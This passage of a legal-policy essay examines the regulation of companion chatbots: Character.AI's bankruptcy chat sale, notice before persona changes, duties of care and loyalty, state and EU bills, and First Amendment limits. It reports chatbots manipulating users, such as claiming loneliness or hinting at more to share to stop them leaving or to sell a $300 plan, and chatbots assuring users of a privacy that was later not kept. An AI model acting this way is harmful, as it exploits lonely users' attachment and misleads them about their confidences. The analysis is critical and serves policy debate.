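Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that the sale affects chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million that users registered as belonging to minors. The original plan also included the risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged.

Whether the company may pass these records on depends partly on what it promised users. The attorneys general say its privacy policy told users that it did not sell personal information. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company contends the policy permits the transfer. The US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, called the policy "ambiguous". The wording matters because, under the Bankruptcy Code, a company that has promised not to share personal information can break that promise in a sale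 only after an independent privacy ombudsman has had a chance to advise the judge.

The characters also promised to keep conversations private. In one exchange that the US Trustee cited, a user asked whether conversations were private and the chatbot replied that it would not share them "without your explicit permission" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a therapist character that told consumer groups' testers their disclosures would stay "just between you and me". These assurances may bind the company under Marks's theory that a chatbot can create duties through what it tells users, although an ordinary contract lawyer would probably point to the terms of service instead.

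The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman. By November 18 he had ordered the appointment, and the US Trustee chose Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert (Oregon Department of Justice, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026). Forty-two attorneys general then asked the court to reject the auction. They want the buyer to remain bound by the original privacy commitments. Under the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed before the auction, however, chats would move without further consent, and promises about users' privacy would end when the sale closed (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026).

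In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer and says the chats will move so that users can keep their characters and histories. It has also agreed not to transfer the accounts of users under 18. This concession matters, but it covers only children the company can identify. The states suspect that it has classified many children's data as adult data, in which case those children's conversations would also go to the buyer.

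An attached user wants the chats transferred in the sale, while a worried one does not. A companion without its history is hardly the same companion, so a court that blocked the transfer to protect users' confidences would end many relationships. Asking each user before moving the chats would respect both wishes. The company could delete the records of anyone who did not answer within a few months, though this would lower the sale price somewhat. Jones wants the court to go further and pause the sale until it knows whether the company built its models from data it had no right to collect.

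### What a duty on ending could contain

| Measure | What it gives the user | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Time to save chats, say goodbye and find other company | Running an old model for longer |
| Gradual end | A softer loss | More exposure if the companion is harmful |
| Export of chats | A record to keep or take to another service | Some engineering, and a risk that someone else in the household reads it |
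| Deletion of chats | Control over confidences | A lower sale price, and lost evidence if the user later sues |
| Continued crisis help | A route to a person in an emergency | Little for a page of helplines, much more for trained staff |

Data export and a page of helplines are cheap enough to require of every provider, including a bankrupt one. Providers should delete users' data only after users have had a chance to export it, and a company facing lawsuits should keep relevant records in a sealed archive that nobody can use for training or advertising.

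Giving users notice before a service closes is the main expense. Character.AI reported losing $8 million to $9 million a month. At that rate, keeping the platform open for a required 90 days before closing it would have lost $24 million to $27 million, about as much as the cash that the winning bidder offered for the whole business. A company that is closing can cut its spending, so the true figure would be lower, but creditors would still pay for the notice period. It would be fairer to make providers set money aside while they are solvent, as British travel companies must do to protect customers who have paid for package holidays.

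Companies will also argue that conditions on a sale drive buyers away, and that a platform without a buyer shuts down for all its users. The banker's account of the early search supports this argument. But the price of the app rose from $10 million to more than $32 million while 42 attorneys general were publicly opposing the sale. The bidders may have been betting that the judge would not impose the states' conditions, so his order will be a better test of the argument than the auction was.

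Urgent safety changes need an exception to the 30-day wait, because users should not have to wait that long for a company to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm. Providers would be tempted to call every change urgent, so the exception could require them to explain the change to users promptly afterwards and let an independent reviewer check the explanation.

### Ana's changed persona

Ana's provider was free to replace its model, and even a duty like a doctor's would not have prevented that. It should have told her in advance, given her a copy of her conversations and, if it could do so safely, let her use the old version for a few more weeks. A company still in business could have afforded all of this.

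The EU's 2019 directive on digital content already requires a company to give reasonable advance notice of a change that has a more than minor negative effect on the customer's use. The customer can then end the contract without charge within 30 days, unless the company lets her keep the unmodified version at no extra cost. A court would have to decide whether a companion's persona is part of the service or only its style. When a company sells companionship with a particular character, that character is surely part of what the customer is paying for.

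If Ana ended the contract, she could ask for the unused part of her $300. A lifetime plan has no fixed length to calculate this from, but at the old monthly price her use so far would have cost $120, which would leave $180. She would not need to prove that the sales message overrode her judgment or that her grief was severe to get the refund.

She could not insist on having the old persona back. Suppose the company replaced the model because it kept telling customers it would be lonely without them. The update would then have removed the behaviour that helped sell her the plan, and perhaps some of what she loved about the companion. The company would have been right to make that change, but it would still have owed her a warning and the $180.

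## A general duty of care and the objections to it

Legislators could address what happened to Ana by amending the companion chatbot laws to ban providers from exploiting an adult's attachment in sales pitches or replacing a persona without warning. They could instead require providers to take reasonable care not to harm their users, and leave regulators and courts to apply that duty to unforeseen situations.

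Road traffic law combines specific rules with a general duty of care. Drivers must stop at red lights, a rule that is easy to follow and enforce. They must also drive with reasonable care, which protects a child who runs after a ball on a street without any signs.

The goodbye experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that a company could easily get round a list of forbidden messages. A ban on claims of loneliness would miss hints that the chatbot has one more thing to share, which are more effective at keeping users from leaving. A company that measures engagement would probably discover this soon after the ban. Under a general duty, changing the wording would not be enough to protect the company, although anyone who sued would still have to show that the delay in leaving had harmed them.

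### Power over intimacy

Fraser and colleagues, who work in law, psychology and information systems, sort the existing rules into three groups. "Locks and blocks" keep children out or stop certain content, relational measures address unhealthy patterns between a user and a chatbot, and accountability measures make the company answer to outsiders. They want all three, but they think that even together these would leave gaps, because each rule deals with a predefined risk. A user can become dependent over months without the chatbot ever writing a forbidden sentence. Meanwhile, the provider decides for millions of people at once how affectionate the companion is, what it remembers and what costs extra.

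Supporters of a general duty of care argue that powerful parties who benefit when weaker ones rely on them should owe something in return, and they find this principle in tort, consumer, employment and public law. They also compare companion chatbots to pollution, because the company earns money from long conversations while users, families and public services deal with any distress that results.

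The comparison with pollution only partly works. A factory's neighbours never bought anything from it, whereas Ana is a customer and suffers most of the harm from her attachment herself. An economist would ask why she doesn't spend her $20 elsewhere. She probably could not foresee the harm when she subscribed, and leaving now would mean losing the companion. That is a good reason for regulation, but it has more to do with customers who cannot easily leave than with harm to outsiders.

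Fraser and colleagues propose a duty that would require providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. A provider could meet the first requirement by selling Ana the lifetime plan politely on an ordinary payment page. The second is close to a duty of loyalty, and might require the provider to tell her that she would be better off paying monthly. Fraser and colleagues' argument about power supports the first requirement more strongly, since a company can have a great deal of power over its customers without having agreed to put them first.

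Fraser and colleagues expect companies to demand more detail about what a general duty of care requires, and they offer the United Kingdom as a warning. It originally planned a broad duty of care for online platforms. Under pressure to say exactly what the duty required, it legislated a set of fairly specific rules, and a platform that follows them is protected from liability. Fraser and colleagues would keep specific rules for known dangers, but a provider that followed every rule could still be in breach of the general duty.

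### Australia, two American states and OpenAI

Fraser and colleagues compared the first New York and California laws with an Australian code and with OpenAI's own rules. They wrote before either state passed its second law, so the comparison understates what both states now require for children.

| | New York and California, 2025 laws | Australia's code | OpenAI's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Chatbots that can act as companions | Services that can produce or give access to harmful material | Users who are in distress or emotionally reliant on ChatGPT |
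| Age limits | None | Required for high-risk systems, optional for medium-risk ones with other safeguards | Age prediction, with different behaviour for under-18s |
| Relationship with the user | Reminders that the chatbot is not human | Few explicit measures | A less emotive model for users in severe distress, or an alert to a parent |
| Accountability | In California, lawsuits and yearly reports on crisis referrals | Complaints system, yearly compliance reports, penalties of up to A$49.9 million | Little outside the company |

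Industry drafted the Australian code, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, approves and enforces it. Providers must have qualified staff assess the risk that their systems will produce pornography, self-harm material or instructions for violence. The code also covers platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which must require their customers to obey Australian law. It could therefore affect people who publish companion software for others to run, whom most other rules don't cover.

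Fraser and colleagues consider this the most balanced of the approaches. One of them has an honorary advisory role with the Commissioner, as the paper discloses. The approach would do almost nothing for Ana, whose companion produced no restricted material. However, the code lets the Commissioner issue guidance on what a risk assessment must cover, and adding emotional dependence to that guidance would be much quicker than passing a new law.

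On relationships, they find OpenAI ahead of all the legislators they studied. Its rules tell ChatGPT to respond to signs of emotional reliance, as well as psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, and to respect a user's ties to other people. When the software detects severe distress, it can move the user to a less emotive model and can alert a child's parents. OpenAI has also proposed involving the emergency services if the parents cannot step in.

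OpenAI admits that reliably detecting distress is the hard part. A false alarm would make a contented user's companion colder mid-conversation, which is roughly what upset Replika's customers in 2023. OpenAI can also change its rules at any time, and outsiders can see little of how it applies them.

### Gaps in European law

The European Union has several laws that affect companion chatbots, but it wrote none of them specifically for companions. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a Paris law clinic, worked with BEUC, Europe's main consumer organisation, to test Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI against these laws. They found that Replika had strong guardrails but also a design that fostered dependence, and that Character.AI produced deceptive and sexualised content without adequate protection.

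Their legal findings help explain why such designs survive. The AI Act's ban on manipulation requires significant harm, which often excludes psychological damage. Data protection law relies partly on consent, which is a weak safeguard when a lonely person is confiding in what feels like a friend. They want the planned Digital Fairness Act to ban addictive features and exploitative personalisation. That would mostly lengthen the list of forbidden features, though they also want to make it easier to get compensation for psychological harm.

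Hong Wu, a legal scholar at Oxford, thinks the problem lies deeper. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026), Wu argues that EU law rests on individual rights and on product safety, and that neither fits harm that develops within a relationship. Three mismatches follow:

- The law looks for the violation of a right, while the harm may lie in how the relationship has developed.
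- It treats vulnerability as a fixed characteristic, while a companion's user may become vulnerable through using it.
- It checks a product, while someone who relies on a companion needs continuing oversight.

Ana's case illustrates the second and third. She was an ordinary customer when she signed up, and any check on the product then would have covered a model the company later replaced.

Wu draws on care ethics to propose a "relational duty of care" that is triggered by a user's serious need and does not depend wholly on anyone having agreed to it. Several companies may share the duty, but the one that operates the app bears most of it. Wu does not treat the operator as a doctor, and counts only one of four types of companion AI as a medical device.

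Wu proposes that courts and regulators use the idea to interpret open terms in existing laws, such as the standard of safety a product must meet, rather than create a free-standing duty. This makes the proposal easier to adopt than most. However, the duty may not cover Ana's sales message, because it requires serious need and her loneliness may not amount to that.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will narrow one gap by covering software and medically recognised damage to psychological health. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. A user could rely on it if a defective companion caused her diagnosed depression, but not for ordinary grief over a lost persona.

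### Bills that would create general duties

The broadest American proposal is North Carolina's Senate Bill 963, *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (North Carolina General Assembly, 2026). It would forbid companies to design chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict" with users' best interests. This duty, called a duty of loyalty in the bill, applies to adults as well as children. A provider could not influence users towards results against their interests, and would have to put their safety first in an emergency. A provider offering companionship would also need reasonably effective systems to detect and prevent emotional dependence, even if they reduced engagement.

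This bill would help Ana more than any of the enacted companion laws would. A companion that claims to be lonely in order to sell her a plan is influencing her towards a result, and she could argue that the result was bad for her. Her difficulty would be that $300 looked like good value at the time.

Legislators have proposed such a duty repeatedly. UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)* describes an earlier bill that contained much the same duty. In 2026, Senator Batch tried to add the duty to a bill on children's social media accounts, but the Senate tabled the proposal (text in North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026)). Senate Bill 963 went to the Senate's rules committee in May. A new General Assembly meets in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

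Campaigners have drafted a narrower version for other states. Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026) would impose safety-by-design requirements on features reasonably likely to cause minors serious harm, including emotional dependence and compulsive use. The bill combines the two approaches by specifying which harms count without limiting the duty to a fixed list of features.

The companion chatbot bill that has attracted the most agreement in Congress, the GUARD Act, would prohibit companies from offering AI companions to minors. Senator Hawley's office announced in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved it unanimously on April 30. The bill would give adults a notice that a chatbot is not human and has no professional credentials.

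Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for a general federal duty instead. The advocacy group points out that no federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children or guard against it. It wants developers and deployers to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, evaluate their products and publish the results.

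Its main argument is that voluntary promises don't last. It reports that large AI companies have kept only about half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, and that leaked documents show Meta trained chatbots to message users first in order to "improve re-engagement and user retention". It also cites a test by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, which in October rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it did not reliably refer teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

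That finding is a serious problem for OpenAI, whose written rules looked good in the comparison. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks OpenAI would probably have caught the failure if the law had required a risk assessment. That is plausible, but an assessment can miss faults it isn't designed to check for. The stronger point is that OpenAI would have had to fix the fault once somebody found it. The proposed duty covers only minors, though, so it would not help Ana.

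### Could Congress override the states?

A federal law could also remove protections users already have. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found six months later that states were increasingly doing so. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

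In June 2026, a House draft proposed to override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It is unclear whether a rule about what a companion chatbot may write to a child would count as a law on development. Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that in the same month the White House offered Congress its support for federal online safety laws, including the Kids Online Safety Act, in return for blocking state AI laws. Senate versions of that act have contained a duty of care towards minors. Children might therefore have benefited from the exchange, but free speech groups objected.

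By September, senators were working on another draft, which would override state AI laws and create a duty of care for AI developers, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The term "duty of care" is misleading for anyone interested in companions, because the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing them. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, mentioned biological and nuclear threats. Such a bill could override the ban on simulated loneliness without replacing it.

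The negotiators had published no text at that point, so nobody outside the talks could say how much state law would survive. The wording will matter a great deal to families who are suing, because Congress can override state statutes and leave ordinary negligence claims alone, or override both.

### What would a provider have to do on Monday?

Companies object that nobody can comply with a duty of care or loyalty without knowing what it requires. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, criticised the 2025 version of North Carolina's duty of loyalty as one of several "sweeping and restrictive" measures. It preferred specific rules, such as limits on virtual rewards for spending more time online.

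ITIF has ample grounds to criticize the current bill. The bill defines best interests as interests "affected by the entrustment of data, labor, or attention", which will not help an engineer decide how warm a companion should be. It defines fifteen terms, including "self-destructing messages", but not emotional dependence. If Ana talks to her companion for two hours a day and still sees her friends, her provider could not tell from the bill whether it has to do anything about her.

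A duty of reasonable care is easier to work with. On Monday morning, Ana's provider could start with these tasks:

1. Have another model play a user who says goodbye, tries to cancel or mentions having no other friends, and read the replies. De Freitas and colleagues needed only 200 conversations per app.
2. Check whether sales offers follow signs of sadness or attempts to leave, and move them to an ordinary payment page.
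3. Write the notice that users will receive before the next change of model, and build a way for them to export their conversations.
4. Give one named person the authority to delay an update, and keep a record of why that person did or didn't.

A company could do everything on this list without a theory of friendship, and doing so would put it in a good position to defend itself. Courts have long applied the same standard to surgeons and lift manufacturers without a complete list of what it requires of them.

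The objection is much stronger for warmth. Kirk and colleagues found that a warmer chatbot makes some users more dependent. But short conversations with a companion chatbot also relieve loneliness. A careful provider could reasonably reduce the warmth or leave it unchanged, and the law should not punish either choice merely because a court would have made the other. Fraser and colleagues suggest that reasonableness and unconscionability, a long-established test for seriously unfair dealing, could limit the duty. They also want regulators and companies to keep developing guidance together.

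Specific rules can be vague too. Levy reported the same complaint about New York's ban on chatbots expressing "personal opinions" to children. Vagueness matters partly because of the penalties, since a company that faces $1,000 for every breach needs to know in advance what counts as one. Legislators could therefore reserve fixed damages for listed conduct, such as pleading for money. For the general duty, a regulator could first order a company to correct a problem and seek penalties only if it refused. Injured users could still claim their actual losses.

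### Speech or product design?

In the United States, rules about affectionate or needy messages must also comply with the First Amendment. The judge in *Garcia* left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. If it is, whether a rule is upheld depends largely on which test a court applies. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its content. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and it usually loses. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to rules on matters such as timing and to most restrictions on truthful advertising. This test requires only an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

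A law that stops a companion chatbot from saying it will be lonely restricts speech based on its content, so it would probably face strict scrutiny. In 2011, the Supreme Court applied that test to a California law against selling violent video games to children and struck it down. California had argued that games differ from books because the player takes part in the story, but the Court saw nothing new in that. Defenders of companion laws would need better evidence of harm than California had.

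Legislators can argue convincingly that they are regulating product design when they limit late-night notifications, because the limit applies whatever the notifications say. The same is true of rules about default settings, memory and age checks. The argument is weaker for rules about a chatbot's affection, which reaches the user as words however the software produces it.

Ana's sales message should be easier to regulate than either side's general arguments suggest, because it asked her to buy something. The Supreme Court's rulings on in-person selling have depended on how open the customer is to pressure. In 1978, it let Ohio discipline a lawyer who had sought work from a young accident victim in her hospital room, where she could not easily weigh the offer. In 1993, it struck down Florida's ban on accountants approaching business clients in person, because those clients were far less open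 to pressure. A companion that asks a widow for $300 as she tries to say goodnight is closer to the lawyer's case than to the accountants'.

A court applying a general duty of care to Ana would have to examine what the companion wrote, even though the duty looks neutral because it applies regardless of the message. Since 1964 the Supreme Court has recognized that awards of damages can violate free speech. An uncertain duty may suppress more speech than a clear ban, because a cautious company will remove anything that might lead to a lawsuit. This is a good reason to apply the duty to testing, selling and notice, and to keep courts out of disputes about a companion's tone.

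Companies are already fighting related rules in court. NetChoice, a trade association for internet businesses, sued on November 13, 2026, over a New York law that requires mental health warnings on social media. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, accuses the state of "forcing services to act as its mouthpieces". Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that a court has blocked a similar measure in Colorado.

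A notice that a chatbot is an AI is easier to defend than a disputed health warning, because courts are more lenient when a law requires a business to state a plain fact. North Carolina's bill goes further and would require providers to tell users that the chatbot is not sentient and cannot experience love or lust. Most experts would probably agree that this is true of today's systems, but the question is contested enough for a company to object that the state is making it take sides. A legislature can avoid that objection by requiring companies to say that the chatbot is software, since the duty to the user doesn't depend on whether software could ever feel anything.

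Rules protecting children are more likely to survive a court challenge than they were in 2011. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, applying intermediate scrutiny. In June 2026, a federal appeals court ruled for Ohio in a challenge to its restrictions on minors' use of social media. *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit’s Ohio Social Media Ruling* (Masnick, 2026), published on Techdirt, criticizes the majority for falling "hook, line, and sinker for the moral panic" and ignoring evidence that social media's effects on children are mixed. Masnick also fears that courts will extend the reasoning well beyond pornography.

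Both rulings concern who may enter a website, so they offer little guidance on what a companion chatbot may write to its users. They would support the GUARD Act more than a ban on chatbots simulating loneliness. Even so, The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups and privacy advocates consider the act's language too broad.

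### A relationship Ana wants

Ana chose her companion and enjoys it. Someone who thinks adults should run their own lives will ask why a legislature should protect her from it. Fraser and colleagues take this objection seriously. They describe users as people who actively work out what these relationships mean to them, and they find little support for the stereotype of the socially deficient user. According to them, loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an intense attachment.

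Some parts of North Carolina's bill do treat Ana as unable to decide for herself how to spend her evenings. At the start of each new interaction, she would have to read that the chatbot is not human and click a button to confirm that she understood, even though she has always known this. The duty to prevent emotional dependence is more intrusive. Her provider might have to decide that two hours is too much and steer her away, although she hasn't asked for this help and may be enjoying herself.

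A ban on needy sales pitches is different because it would remove only one of the company's ways of selling Ana the plan. Respect for her choices supports the ban, since she had chosen to say goodbye and the message was meant to change her mind.

Some adults might enjoy a companion that begs them to stay as part of a romantic story. A provider could offer this as a setting that is off by default and excludes requests for real money. That arrangement would be hard to call oppressive.

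A user's own judgments can also conflict. Ana might decide at breakfast to stop chatting at ten each night, but carry on when ten o'clock comes. The law could require providers to let her set a limit in advance and to stop the companion from talking her out of it, much as some countries let gamblers bar themselves from betting sites. The state would then enforce her own judgment about her life, and users who never set a limit would notice no difference.

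### Lost comfort and private conversations

A provider that fears lawsuits may protect itself in ways that harm its users. It could make every companion formal, or close the account of anyone who mentions depression. Teo and colleagues note that companions reportedly help with loneliness and mental health. The people who most need that help may also seem to the provider to be the greatest legal risk.

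A general duty can take account of this better than a ban can, if it counts the loss of a companion as a harm. Closing a distressed user's account without warning might then breach the duty. Fraser and colleagues say that providers should introduce restrictions gradually and with adequate notice, and that companies have so far done this badly. Courts would still see more cases of too little caution than of too much, because the family of a user who died may sue, but the many users whose conversations became slightly duller will not.

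Privacy is a harder problem, because a provider cannot detect dependence without monitoring users. North Carolina's bill would require companies to detect emotional dependence in individual users, but also to remove anything that links a user to an interaction before storing or analysing the data. It would allow pseudonyms, so a company might follow "user 4817" over several months. But if the software flagged that user as being in trouble, someone would have to identify her.

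A provider can meet much of a duty of care without anyone reading real conversations. It can use simulated users to test how a companion responds to a goodbye, a cancellation or a mention of suicide. It can compare total sales after different messages, and it can tell users about a new model knowing only their contact details. The remaining problems are crises and slow-growing dependence. Automated checks of conversations seem justified for detecting suicidal intent, but much less so for detecting dependence. To address dependence, a provider could show users how many hours they spend with the companion and let them decide what to do.

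### Small companies and large ones

Critics also warn that heavy duties protect big companies from competition, since only they can afford the lawyers. North Carolina's bill would impose a duty of loyalty on any provider with more than $100,000 in yearly revenue, which an app could reach with about 420 subscribers paying what Ana pays. A free app would be covered if it had more than 5,000 monthly users for at least half the year. The bill would also require a licence for chatbots that deal substantially with health information. Applicants would need controlled trials, yearly outside audits and liability insurance, which a two-person company could not realistically manage.

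A bill in the Kentucky Legislature avoids the problem by covering only companion platforms with more than ten million registered users worldwide. It would cover Replika but exempt many smaller apps. Americans for Responsible Innovation suspects that teenagers are already moving to chatbots with fewer safeguards, so a high threshold might send them to apps the law does not cover.

A duty of reasonable care suits small companies better than a licensing requirement does, because the precautions can depend on the size of the risk as well as the cost. Almost anyone who can build a companion chatbot can run two hundred simulated goodbyes. The wellness app Flourish never manipulated users when they left, so a company does not need to be the size of OpenAI to treat users well at the end of a conversation.

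In *Intimacy on Autopilot*, Branch (2025) answers the complaint about innovation by pointing out that cars, food and medicines remain profitable under far stricter rules. Branch, an advocate at Public Citizen, also wants independent testing for any companion that claims to improve mental wellbeing. The comparison with medicines should worry small developers, though, because few start-ups can pay for a clinical trial. Public funding for shared tests would help, as would published safety ratings like those crash-testing organisations give cars.

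Large companies also have more influence over what the rules say. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write chatbot safety rules in ways that exempt some of their key products. *Nebraska's LB 525 As A Model for AI Chatbot Legislation* (Wham, 2026), published on a website run by the industry association CCIA, recommends one of the enacted state laws. A detailed statute contains many definitions that lobbyists can try to change, and an exemption can look like a technicality if nobody notices which product it covers. A short general duty has fewer places to insert an exemption, but it leaves more for lawyers to argue about afterwards, and OpenAI can afford those lawyers much more easily than a company with 420 subscribers.
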